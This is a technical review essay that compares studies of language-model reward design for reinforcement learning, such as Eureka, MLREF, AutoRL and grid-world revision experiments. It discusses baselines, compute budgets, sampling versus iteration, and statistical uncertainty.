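| Mean normalised score | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
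| Each task limited to 0–3 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| Without the cabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

MLREF opened the cabinet much more reliably than the other methods, with a success rate of 0.997 compared with 0.701 for RF-Agent and 0.397 for Eureka. But its score on this task is 13.7 because the calculation divides by the expert's tiny advantage over the sparse reward. With the limits Ma and colleagues used, Eureka has the highest mean score of the three.

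### ARBO and RDA

In the study by Li and colleagues, ARBO had the highest average success rate over ten Bi-DexHands tasks, at 0.918, compared with 0.792 for Eureka and 0.014 for the sparse reward. Each score is the best a search had found so far, measured with one training seed. The comparison did not include the experts' rewards. The 29.9% improvement that Li and colleagues report is relative to the average of five other automated methods, so it does not measure the gain over the experts' rewards.

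They do compare the searches with the benchmarks' own rewards on walking robots and traffic signals. On the walking tasks, ARBO led early, but the other methods later closed most of the gap. On the traffic networks, where the simulator provides delay data at every step, all the methods finished at nearly the same level, with ARBO slightly below the average of the others. For operating a power grid, the reference was a policy that does nothing, so we can again learn little from it about the improvement over an expert's reward.

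Lee and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for RDA, the system that uses video feedback. They trained agents on the experts' shaped rewards and on rewards that RDA and Eureka wrote from scratch, both using GPT-5. Each result came from three seeds. They trained the agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored past experience as well as the current policy's attempts.

On 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, the average success rate was 0.74 for the experts' rewards, 0.87 for Eureka and 0.90 for RDA. RDA was the only method to solve PlugCharger, in which a robot arm must plug a charger into a socket. Going from complete failure to complete success on one of 12 tasks adds 0.08 to the average, so this task could account for up to half of RDA's lead over the experts' rewards.

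The four tasks from HumanoidBench require a humanoid to do longer jobs, such as delivering a package or opening a door and leaving. Average success was 0.08 with the experts' rewards, 0.42 with RDA's and slightly higher with Eureka's. These gains are large, but they are measured against rewards that almost never worked. Some of RDA's advantage may also come from its warm starts, since its agents can inherit training from earlier rounds.

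### The same method can score very differently

Eureka's scores vary greatly between studies, even on the same task. On Kettle, its success rate was 0.965 in Li and colleagues' study but 0.441 in Liu and colleagues'. On DoorCloseOutward, in which two hands have to operate a door, the rates were 0.972 and 0.266, respectively. Eureka wrote the reward from scratch in both studies.

Several differences in method could explain these gaps. Li and colleagues used the language model MiniMax-M2.7 and reported the best score found during the search. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and averaged the scores of five new agents trained after the search ended. Since these choices can change one method's success rate by 50 percentage points or more, an expert's score from one study is a poor baseline for a reward tested in another.

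## What should a refined reward be compared with?

A higher score alone doesn't show why a new reward did better than the expert's. The expert's formula may have needed only different coefficients, or the training algorithm may have needed only different settings. To test such explanations, researchers train more groups of agents, called comparison arms, each leaving out part of the full method.

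### The comparison arms

If the refined reward clearly outscores one of these arms, the explanation in the last column cannot account for the whole gain.

| Comparison arm | How to run it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised human reward | Train new agents on the expert's formula | The expert's reward was already as good |
| Sparse reward | Train on the task metric itself | The agent could have learned the task without shaping |
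| Human reward, retuned coefficients | Keep the expert's terms and search over their weights and constants | The old formula needed only better numbers |
| Human reward, retuned settings | Keep the expert's formula and search over the learning rate, discount factor and so on | The human reward needed only a better-tuned algorithm |
| Search from scratch | Run the same loop without showing the expert's reward | The language model did not need the expert's reward |
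| Best-of-N sampling | Draw all candidates independently and keep the best | Trying many candidates is enough, without revising the winners |
| Revision without feedback | Ask for improved versions but withhold the training results | Repeated rewriting is enough, without information from training |

The unrevised and sparse rewards need only a few training runs. The other baselines are searches, so they need as many runs as the full method for a fair comparison. If the full method also trains its final agent for longer, the agent trained on the human reward needs the same extra steps.

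When a search starts from an expert's reward, the best-of-N arm should also include that reward in the prompt for every sample. Otherwise the arm lacks both the expert's formula and the revisions, and a lower score could come from either. Ma and colleagues ran their sampling arm from scratch, with 32 candidates, as many as Eureka tries in two rounds. In their reduced-feedback arm, GPT-4 still received the task metric and lost only the values of the separate reward terms, so a prompt with no training results would be a stricter control. Both arms scored below the full loop.

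Best-of-N sampling can be a strong baseline because candidate rewards differ so much in quality. The more they vary, the further the best of many draws will be above the average. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents a search that needs no human-written metric, and describes the candidates as a high-variance search space in which even low-cost language models can find good rewards.

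### Better numbers or a better formula?

A language model that improves a reward may have found a better formula, or just better numbers for the old one. Retuning the human reward's coefficients separates the two. A numerical optimiser with no knowledge of the task keeps the expert's terms and chooses new weights for them. With F for the task metric, the gain then splits into two parts:

F(refined) − F(human) = [F(retuned) − F(human)] + [F(refined) − F(retuned)]

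The first bracket is the gain from better coefficients in the old formula, and the second is the remaining gain, which is attributed to new structure. In Kettle, for example, Eureka's revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. If a retuned version of the expert's reward reached 0.80, better coefficients could account for 69 of the 80 percentage points, but only nine if it reached 0.20. The second bracket overstates the role of structure if the optimiser fails to find good coefficients, so the retuning has to be thorough.

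It also matters which numbers the optimiser may change. The expert's pouring term on Kettle, 0.5 − 2D, penalises an early grasp because it is negative when the spout's distance D is large. Multiplying the term by a weight cannot change that. If the optimiser can also change the 0.5, it can reproduce almost everything GPT-4 did. Written out, GPT-4's pouring term is 5 − 10D, and its two hand terms act roughly like weights of 0.3 and 0.2 on the hands' distances, so four numbers describe nearly the whole revision.

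### AutoRL: searching the weights of expert-written terms

Chiang, Faust and colleagues at Google did this kind of numerical search several years before Eureka, in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018). They trained a wheeled robot to navigate buildings with a laser scanner. For driving to a goal, the reward was a weighted sum of six terms: a constant for each step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, clearance from obstacles and a bonus for arriving. Their system, AutoRL, first searched for the weights that made the robot reach its goal most often. It then fixed the reward and searched over the sizes of the neural networks' layers. Training 1,000 agents took 12 days.

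The paper's abstract reports success rates 23% and 26% higher than those of comparison methods, but these methods were planners that do not learn. The gains over hand-tuned reinforcement learning were smaller. In buildings the agents had not seen, the success rate for following a path was 98.7%, compared with 88.3% for the hand-tuned version, and the success rate for driving to a goal was 89%, compared with 86.5%.

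The gap during training was wider, at 0.90 against 0.54 for driving to a goal. However, AutoRL also tuned how close the robot had to come for a goal or waypoint to count as reached. This distance is part of the metric, so the two training scores may not measure the same thing.

The agents also moved differently on the path-following task. The hand-tuned agent alternated between driving forwards and backwards and twirled along its route, while AutoRL's agent drove smoothly forwards. Because the scanner covered only 220 degrees, the twirling robot could not detect obstacles behind it. New weights can therefore change how an agent behaves, even when the reward's terms stay the same. How much the weights contributed here is uncertain, because Chiang and colleagues also changed the network sizes. They also did not test spending an equal budget on tuning the learning algorithm's settings.

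Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, compared tuning the reward with tuning the learning algorithm on four simulated MuJoCo tasks: a running ant, a two-legged walker, a running humanoid and a humanoid that has to stand up. One search changed the weights of the standard human-written reward and kept the default algorithm settings. The other kept the standard reward and changed settings such as the learning rate and discount factor. Searches covered up to 1,000 agents, and Faust and colleagues describe the two as having the same training budget.

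Tuning the reward led to greater distance travelled or height reached than tuning the settings on all four tasks with SAC, but only on the walker and the running humanoid with PPO. The advantage was small on the simpler tasks, but it was 489% on the running humanoid with SAC. Faust and colleagues also give a figure of 64% for this humanoid, presumably with PPO, though they don't name the algorithm.

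These scores probably overstate how well both tuned arms perform relative to the default reward, because each search kept the best of up to 1,000 trained agents and Faust and colleagues do not describe retraining the winners with new seeds. The searches also used a lot of compute. With PPO, one humanoid agent trained for about 158 million environment steps, so a full search of 1,000 agents would have taken about 158 billion.

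*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) places AutoRL and Eureka in one history, in which language models replaced the numerical tuning of predefined terms. Ma and colleagues cite AutoRL as an early method that could search only over parameters in a given template. They do not include it as a baseline, although the comparison would have measured how much Eureka gains from being free to write new code.

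### Tuning the weights and the settings together

The best weights for a reward may depend on the algorithm's settings, and the best settings on the weights. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested this by tuning one, the other or both with the same budget. Write R_w for a human-written reward with weights w, and A_θ for the training algorithm with settings θ. The default values are w₀ and θ₀. The three searches are:

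- settings only: choose θ to maximise F(A_θ(R_w₀))
- weights only: choose w to maximise F(A_θ₀(R_w))
- both: choose θ and w to maximise F(A_θ(R_w))

The joint search can reach every combination that the other two searches can, so it could never do worse than them with unlimited computing. With limited computing, it might do worse because it has more numbers to choose.

For the simulated humanoid, the reward is:

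R = α × (w₁ × distance + w₂ × healthy − w₃ × force)

- distance = how far the robot moved in this step
- healthy = a bonus for still being able to walk
- force = a measure of the forces on the joints

The default weights are 1.25, 5 and 0.1. The search could choose values from 0 to 10 for the first two and from 0 to 1 for the third. Dierkes and colleagues set each upper limit at the next power of ten above the default, because they expect practitioners to know roughly how important each term is but not the exact ratios.

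The factor α scales the whole reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy earns the most, but it affects SAC, which also encourages the agent to vary its actions, because a larger reward makes that encouragement relatively weaker. A new reward could therefore beat the expert's under SAC simply because its values are larger, so retuning the human reward should include tuning its scale. Dierkes and colleagues tuned the scale for SAC on two of their four tasks.

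Dierkes and colleagues used an optimiser called DEHB, which starts many combinations with short training runs and gives more steps only to the promising ones. They averaged three seeds for each score. One search used as many environment steps as 133 full training runs with PPO, or 80 with SAC. They repeated every search five times and trained ten new agents on each result.

The table lists median scores on the task metric. In LunarLander, a probe has to land as quickly as possible. Ant and Humanoid have to travel as far as they can, and in Wipe a robot arm cleans dirt off a tabletop.

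| Task and algorithm | Defaults | Weights only | Settings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| LunarLander, SAC (lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6785 | 6706 | 8111 | 8049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4196 | 4464 | 4826 | 5433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3273 | 5284 | 4881 | 6033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Retuning the weights alone raised the Humanoid score by 61% with SAC but only 6% with PPO. Part of the difference may come from the scale α, which only the SAC search could change. Retuning the settings alone added 49% with SAC and 15% with PPO. With PPO, tuning both added 29%, about the same as the 30% gain of Eureka's reward over the official one on the MuJoCo humanoid. The two figures come from different simulators and metrics, so they are not directly comparable, but tuning weights and settings can produce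 a gain of this size without a new formula.

In the best PPO result for Humanoid, the three weights were 9.28, 2.82 and 0.94. The default reward puts four times as much weight on staying healthy as on distance, while the tuned reward puts over three times as much on distance as on staying healthy. Faust and colleagues found something similar with SAC, where the best weight on survival was about a fifteenth of the weight on speed.

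The two studies differ on whether tuning the reward weights or the settings helps more. Faust and colleagues got better results from tuning the reward in six of eight cases, while Dierkes and colleagues got better results from tuning the settings in five of seven, including Ant with SAC (8282 against 7927). Their simulators and budgets differed, so neither result is likely to hold generally. A researcher who retunes only one of the two could easily pick the less useful one for the task.

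Dierkes and colleagues also mapped how reward weights and PPO settings interact on LunarLander. For a pair of one weight and one setting, they tried every combination of 100 values of each with ten seeds, for a total of 100,000 training runs. The best weight on distance changed a lot with the settings, and the best weight on speed changed less. The best weight on tilting stayed near zero almost regardless of the settings, so the expert probably did not need that term.

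The joint search needed little extra compute. Using SAC and optimizing for the average score, it matched the better of the two separate searches after about a third of its steps. Even a crude version, in which DEHB tuned the settings but drew the weights at random, scored 5913 on Humanoid with SAC, close to the full joint search's 6033.

Small differences in the table are less certain because each arm has only five searches, and results could vary widely between searches. For LunarLander with PPO, the best weights found gave a landing time of 207 under the default settings, but the median weights-only search reached only 287. Retuning the human reward only once could therefore make it look much worse than it is.

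The Wipe results also show why all experimental conditions need the same task metric. Tuning the weights raised the cleaning score from 101 to 108, but agents trained with the tuned weights scored only 77 under the default reward, compared with 108 for agents trained on the defaults. The default reward includes a bonus for staying in contact with the table, so an agent can score higher by leaving some dirt and keeping contact than by finishing quickly.

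### When the settings favour the human reward

Retuning can also help the new reward. Write θ_h for the PPO settings, tuned for the human rewards, that Ma and colleagues used for every arm. The gain they measured and the gain after retuning are:

measured gain = F(A_θ_h(R_new)) − F(A_θ_h(R_human))

retuned gain = max over θ of F(A_θ(R_new)) − max over θ of F(A_θ(R_human))

If θ_h is already the best choice for the human reward, retuning leaves that reward's score unchanged and can only raise the new reward's score. The gain measured without retuning would then be too low. Ma and colleagues suspect an effect of this kind on the two-handed tasks, where performance rose less smoothly during training with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones.

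The bias may be smaller than it seems, because Eureka also selects its rewards under θ_h. A candidate that needs a different learning rate scores badly and is not selected, so the selected reward suits these settings to some extent. Benchmark settings can also be far from ideal for the human reward, as the 49% gain on Humanoid with SAC shows. If retuning would help the human reward more than the new one, fixed settings favour the new reward.

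Retuning every arm removes this bias in either direction. After the reward search ends, researchers run the same settings search for each reward, with the same ranges and number of trials, then train new agents with new seeds. Singh and colleagues did much the same in their grid world. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out that researchers can also search over what the policy observes and the situations in which it trains. A fair comparison either keeps these choices the same across arms or tunes them for every arm.

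This takes a lot of compute for simulated robots. At the PPO budget of Dierkes and colleagues, tuning the settings for one human reward and one refined reward would take the equivalent of 266 full training runs per task, in addition to the up to 400 runs in Eureka's five searches. Across all 29 of Eureka's tasks, this would add 7,714 runs. Tuning the settings separately for each of the 80 candidates in a single search would take 10,640 runs, so it makes more sense to retune only the finalists. Short trial runs reduce the compute further, but they may rule out a reward that starts slowly and does well later.

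Tuning the settings equally for both rewards still leaves their search budgets unequal. If the refined reward received 400 candidate runs and another 133 to tune its settings, a human reward with only 133 runs has been optimised much less. A compute-matched control would use all 533 runs to search jointly over the human reward's coefficients and settings.

### Which arms did the main studies include?

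Ma and colleagues ran most of the arms in the table, but their baselines do not include a human reward with retuned coefficients or retuned PPO settings. Eureka's gains therefore come from both better coefficients and new reward structure, in unknown proportions.

RF-Agent, MLREF, RDA and ARBO compare their results with unrevised or sparse rewards and other automated searches, but not with a human-written reward whose numerical values have been tuned. Beating another language-model search does not replace that comparison, because much of both searches' scores may come from better numerical values.

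AutoRL and the joint search of Dierkes and colleagues include the missing experimental conditions, but neither tests rewards with new terms. The effects of better numbers and of language-model rewards have therefore been measured on different tasks. Measuring both on Kettle would take little compute, since the expert's reward and GPT-4's revision differ in roughly four numbers. A numerical optimiser could search over those numbers with the same 65 candidate runs that Eureka has when it starts from a human reward.

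## At an equal search budget, does iteration beat sampling?

Revising the best candidates adds something only if the search does better than one that makes the same number of independent attempts. To test this, researchers have to give both searches an equal budget, which they can define in several ways.

### Drawing up the budget

When Eureka writes rewards from scratch, it uses up to 400 training runs per task to search (5 restarts × 5 rounds × 16 candidates), plus five for the final evaluation. The expert's reward gets only the five evaluation runs. The expert may have tried many versions while building the benchmark, but there is no record of how many.

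A sampling control with the same budget would draw 400 rewards independently and keep the best. Whether the two budgets are equal depends on what one counts.

Most reward studies measure search budget by the number of candidates. Liu and colleagues gave Eureka one search of 5 × 16 = 80 candidates and set RF-Agent to 80 tree updates. Their own system, MLREF, ran three restarts with nine rounds of three candidates each, or 81 in total. All three systems wrote rewards from scratch. The totals are nearly equal, but MLREF had three chances at a good start and returned the best result, while Eureka had one. Some of the difference between their scores could therefore come from the restarts rather than MLREF's reusable modules.

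Two methods that try the same number of candidates can use different numbers of environment steps. Each candidate in this study trained for 3,000 epochs, so a search used about 240,000. The five final agents trained for 20,000 epochs each, which adds 100,000, or 29% of the total. A count of candidates leaves out these final runs and would not change if one method trained its candidates for twice as long. A candidate that crashes immediately also counts the same as one that trains to the end. If a quarter of a method's candidates crash immediately, the method can try about 107 candidates using the environment steps of 80 full runs.

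Tokens are a third possible unit. MLREF calls the language model separately to analyse past results, plan changes, write code and choose weights, whereas Eureka writes each candidate in a single answer. The gap in token use can be much larger. ARBO, which lets an agent plan the search, read about 45 times as many tokens per candidate as Eureka. With as many tokens as ARBO, Eureka could expand a search of 80 candidates to about 3,600, each of which would need a training run. Matching tokens alone therefore makes little sense when training uses most of the compute.

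### What Eureka's ablations cover

Eureka's first round is best-of-N sampling with N = 16. On average, the best rewards from this round scored below the experts' rewards, and Eureka overtook the experts only in later rounds. Those rounds also added candidates, so Ma and colleagues controlled for the larger number with an ablation that sampled 32 candidates without iterating. Sampling alone scored lower on average than two rounds of Eureka on both Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands.

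A simple calculation makes this result plausible. If the quality of first drafts follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 drafts will average about 1.77 and the best of 32 about 2.07, so 16 more drafts add only 0.30. If Eureka's 16 revisions vary as much as the first drafts, their average quality needs to be only 0.30 for the best of them to reach 2.07. That is about a sixth of the best first draft's lead over an average draft. If the revisions vary half as much, their average needs to be about two thirds of that lead. In real searches, noisy training can also make a mediocre draft look like the best one.

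Ma and colleagues conclude that the revisions are indispensable to Eureka's final performance, but their ablation matches the search budget of only the first two of five rounds. It has no arm with 80 independent candidates, let alone 400. Later revisions start from a better reward, which may leave less to improve. When Liu and colleagues ran Eureka with a newer language model, it did well in its early rounds and then levelled off. On CatchAbreast, another two-handed task, its best score per round fell sharply after a strong first round. Sampling 80 independent candidates could compete strongly with iteration on such a task.

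When Ma and colleagues removed the values of the separate reward terms from the training feedback, leaving only the task metric, the average human-normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with a greater loss on tasks with many joints. Both versions of the search revised their best candidates and tried the same number of candidates, so the reward-term values seem to have helped GPT-4 choose better edits. The size of the loss is less certain, because one or two tasks can dominate an average of normalised scores.

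### Revising rewards in grid worlds

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a more extensive set of controls in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Their main experiments use MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees a 7 × 7 area and chooses among seven actions, such as turning, moving forward and picking something up. In the DoorKey tasks, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key and fetch an object from behind a locked door.

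Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, writes the first reward function from scratch. The human-written rewards are only a baseline. The procedure then repeats these steps up to three times:

1. An agent trains with PPO on the current reward for 500 episodes, a short trial that Wang and colleagues call a probe.
2. If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of its attempts, the revisions stop.
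3. Otherwise, fixed rules look for signs of failure. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking. If both numbers are below 0.1, the warning is that the shaping may be too weak.
4. Haiku receives the old code, the results, any warnings and a short list of common mistakes, and writes a new version.

Finally, a new agent trains on the latest version for 3,000 episodes, for a total of up to 4,500. Unlike Eureka, this procedure never goes back to an earlier version that did better, and the third revision goes into the final training without a probe. The procedure therefore tests revision with almost no selection, unlike best-of-N sampling, which picks the best of several candidates without revising any.

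In one DoorKey-8×8 search, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key. The holding bonus encourages the agent to keep the key and leave the door shut. The success rate in the probe was 29%. Haiku removed the bonus and added a reward for reaching new parts of the grid, which raised the rate to 67%, and further changes raised it to 78%. The third revision dropped the exploration rewards and penalised the agent for standing still too long. An agent trained on this version for 3,000 episodes succeeded 99% of the time.

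The table lists average success rates in per cent over the last 100 training episodes, using ten seeds. Each seed had its own model-written reward.

| Task | Sparse | Human-written | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 85.3 | 99.7 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 97.6 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 29.2 | 31.2 | 86.7 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 18.9 | 15.8 | 24.3 |
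| LavaGap | 64.4 | 63.1 | 38.2 | 54.4 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 23.3 |

Revision improved on the first draft in all six tasks, but it beat the human-written reward by a wide margin only on KeyCorridor. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did better with the sparse reward than with the revised or human-written one. On three harder tasks, no method succeeded more than 8% of the time.

The KeyCorridor result is also unstable. Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure with its default settings in several smaller experiments of three to five seeds each, and their average success rates ranged from 35% to 71%. The 86.7% in the table is higher than any of these.

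### Three drafts or three revisions?

In the sampling control, best-of-3, Haiku wrote three rewards independently and an agent trained on each for 500 episodes. The best reward was then used for the final 3,000 episodes. The maximum of 4,500 episodes is the same as for the revision procedure. Two other arms used revision with less information in the prompt. Success rates are in per cent.

| Arm | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
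|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 58.3 | 31.2 | 15.8 |
| Best of three drafts | 92.3 | 60.1 | 24.3 |
| Revision with results only | 68.6 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Revision with results and list of mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 | not tested |
| Full revision with warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 | 24.3 |

Choosing the best of three drafts produced 87% of the full procedure's gain over a single draft on DoorKey-8×8, about half on KeyCorridor, and all on UnlockPickup. Selection works well here partly because the drafts differ so much in quality. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of draft affected the outcome far more than the training seed did.

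The remaining gaps between revision and best-of-3 are uncertain. The difference is 5.3 percentage points on DoorKey-8×8 (95% interval −3.8 to 21.4) and 26.6 points on KeyCorridor (−2.6 to 54.8). Ten seeds are too few to tell whether revision has a large advantage on KeyCorridor or none. The smaller experiments make a large advantage less likely, because their averages are lower and the best-of-3 result of 60.1% falls within the range of those averages.

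### Feedback from training or advice in the prompt?

In the results-only arm, Haiku received the success rate and average reward but no warnings or list of mistakes. On KeyCorridor and UnlockPickup, its revisions did worse on average than the first drafts in the main experiment. This may be because the procedure always continues from the latest version, so a poorly informed revision can replace a good draft. Eureka's search with reduced feedback is partly protected against this because it stores the best reward it has found.

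Adding the list of mistakes restored much of the lost performance. The list covers three mistakes: adding a bonus at every step, confusing the numbers that stand for actions, and making the bonuses too small. It stays the same whatever happens in training. On KeyCorridor, adding it closed 59 points of the 75-point gap between the results-only arm and the full procedure.

The warnings, which depend on training, added another 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but both intervals include zero. One seed accounts for nearly all of the DoorKey gap. With that seed, the agent succeeded 1% of the time without the warnings and 100% with them, which alone raises the ten-seed average by 9.9 points. The warnings may have made this search succeed, but one case is weak evidence.

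Some warnings may also do harm. When Wang and colleagues switched off the reward-hacking rule, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% over three seeds. They suspect that the rule flagged useful rewards early in training, before the agent had learned to finish the task, and that Haiku then made those rewards worse. Three seeds are too few to confirm this, because the results vary so much between repetitions.

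If fixed advice helps this much, the first prompt should include it too. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in which the first draft and the revisions used the same advice and a complete description of the environment. Both arms started from the same draft and used the same training seed. The researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5, a stronger Anthropic model.

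| Language model | Task | First draft (%) | After revision (%) | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
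| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

With the better prompt, Haiku's first drafts scored about 21 points higher on each task than in the main experiment. Opus 5's first drafts on KeyCorridor were far better than Haiku's revised rewards. Changing the prompt or the model could therefore help more than adding rounds of revision, and neither change requires extra training runs.

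None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for six tests, but this is weaker evidence against revision than it may seem. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved the result with four seeds and left it unchanged with the other six. Wang and colleagues' test calculates how often randomly assigning plus and minus signs to the differences would give a result at least this large. Four non-zero differences allow only 16 combinations of signs, two of which are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125. Multiplying by six gives the corrected value of 0.75. The test therefore could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, even though revision never made the result worse. For DeepSeek on DoorKey-8×8, by contrast, there was almost nothing left to improve.

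### Combining selection with revision

Wang and colleagues also built a small search that works more like Eureka. Haiku writes two rewards, an agent trains on each for 375 episodes, and the better one goes back to Haiku with its results but without warnings. Haiku then writes two revisions, each of which is also trained on for 375 episodes, and the best of the four rewards is used for the final training. This search uses four language-model answers and 4,500 episodes, the same as the maximum for the procedure with warnings.

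It averaged higher on both tasks, with 98.4% against 94.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% against 46.5% on KeyCorridor. Neither difference is statistically clear, but the result suggests that comparing versions can make up for less detailed feedback.

We cannot tell from this result whether the two revisions helped, because the search also had four candidates to choose from. A suitable control would be to draw four rewards independently with the same prompt, train on each for 375 episodes and keep the best. The earlier best-of-3 arm cannot serve as this control because it came from the experiment in which the first drafts had less guidance.

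### Evidence from program search

Language models also search for programs that solve mathematical and engineering problems, using loops much like Eureka's. The studies below compare iteration and sampling on more kinds of problems and with larger budgets, though they do not involve reward functions.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple methods against specialised search systems. One is best-of-N sampling. The other, which they call sequential conditioned sampling, generates programs in batches and includes earlier working programs in each new prompt, chosen at random regardless of score.

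| Problems | Budget for each method | Specialised system | Matched or beaten by best-of-N | Matched or beaten by sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 of model use | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Sequential sampling was competitive in all three areas, while plain sampling lost most of the machine-learning competitions. So showing the model earlier programs seems to help with some problems, even without selecting the best ones. The individual wins are less reliable, because ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem.

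Hints in the prompt mattered here too. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found its best known result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. How people set up a problem could matter even more. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one of the mathematical problems so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better). The equivalent in reward design would be to change which variables the reward may use.

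They also found a problem with how the searches selected designs. Each design was a sequence of language-model calls for answering competition maths questions, and the searches chose among them using a small, noisy test. On new questions, the winners' accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points. The new questions were probably harder, but the accuracy of a simple majority vote over several answers dropped by only about five points. Retesting the top fifth of the designs more thoroughly led to a better choice. A reward search could similarly retrain its best few candidates with new seeds.

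#### Matching by tokens

A revision usually uses more tokens than an independent draft because the prompt contains earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured token use in 600 searches covering three search systems and five tasks. A candidate from one of these systems used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. For the same number of tokens, sampling could make nearly six times as many attempts.

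At equal token cost, the search systems scored at most 5% higher than sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, they scored 23 to 28% higher. The goal in this problem is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Good solutions seem to benefit from many small improvements.

Matching the number of tokens instead of the number of candidates changed the results little. The average ratio of the search systems' scores to those of sampling fell from 1.09 to 1.07. The largest correction came from checking the programs. On a task about scheduling 300 transactions, one search scored 5.06 times as high as sampling by using a program that scheduled only three of them. Excluding such programs lowered the ratio to 1.02.

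The small margins may also not hold for other models or longer searches. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search systems did 30% better than sampling on average across three of the tasks. Oved and colleagues could compare the methods only up to the number of independent samples they had drawn, and at that point the search systems were still improving while sampling had nearly levelled off.

For reward search, the advantage of cheap samples depends on the cost of training. Let r be the language-model cost of a revision, s the cost of an independent draft, and T the cost of training an agent on either. For the price of one revised candidate, a researcher can afford this many independent ones:

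(r + T) / (s + T)

If r is six times s and training is free, the ratio is 6. It falls to 1.45 if training costs ten times as much as a draft, and to 1.05 if training costs a hundred times as much. Training is usually the main expense in robot simulation, so equal numbers of candidates cost about the same there. In small grid worlds, tokens can cost more than training. The 466 language-model requests in the three-model test by Wang and colleagues cost an estimated $9.49, or about two cents each, and a short training run on an ordinary processor may well cost less than two cents.

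#### More restarts or more rounds?

A fixed number of candidates can go into many short searches or a few long ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined this choice with the same three search systems and five tasks. They used logs of 40 restarts with 200 rounds each to calculate the expected best score for every combination of restarts and rounds.

The best way to split the budget between restarts and rounds varied widely. On a task about distributing language models across servers, with a budget of about 800 candidates, EvoX did best with four restarts of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 restarts of 22 rounds. The number of restarts also affected which system scored highest. On a task about sending data between cloud servers, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three systems with one restart and the highest with 40.

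Ma and colleagues used five restarts of five rounds in all their Eureka experiments. The same 400 training runs could instead be divided into one search of 25 rounds or 25 restarts of a single round, which would be pure sampling. The best split may well depend on the task, as it does in program search.

### Sampling revisions of an expert's reward

The reward-function experiments above all compare sampling with revision when a language model writes the first draft. If the search instead starts from an expert's reward, the sampling arm would generate 64 independent revisions, each based on that reward and its training feedback, in place of Eureka's four rounds of 16 revisions.

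On Kettle, this control might do as well as the full loop, because the revision that Ma and colleagues print for this task is a single step from the expert's reward. If one round of 16 attempts can produce most of Eureka's gain there, later rounds can add little. Iteration would have a better chance of beating sampling on a task that needs several changes to the reward in sequence, each suggested by the previous agent's behaviour.

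## Does the gain come from the reward or from extra training?

Sometimes the agent trained on a revised reward also trains for longer than the agent trained on the original. On Ant, for example, MLREF outscored the expert's reward, but its agent had trained for longer. In such cases, the higher score could come from the new reward, the extra training or both. To find out which, researchers can train agents on each reward for both lengths of time.

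### The two-by-two design

The design needs four groups of agents:

| | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward | F(old, short) | F(old, long) |
| New reward | F(new, short) | F(new, long) |

F is the task metric, averaged over several seeds. The total gain, from the old reward with short training to the new reward with long training, has three parts:

F(new, long) − F(old, short) = reward effect + training effect + interaction

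- reward effect = F(new, short) − F(old, short), the gain from changing only the reward
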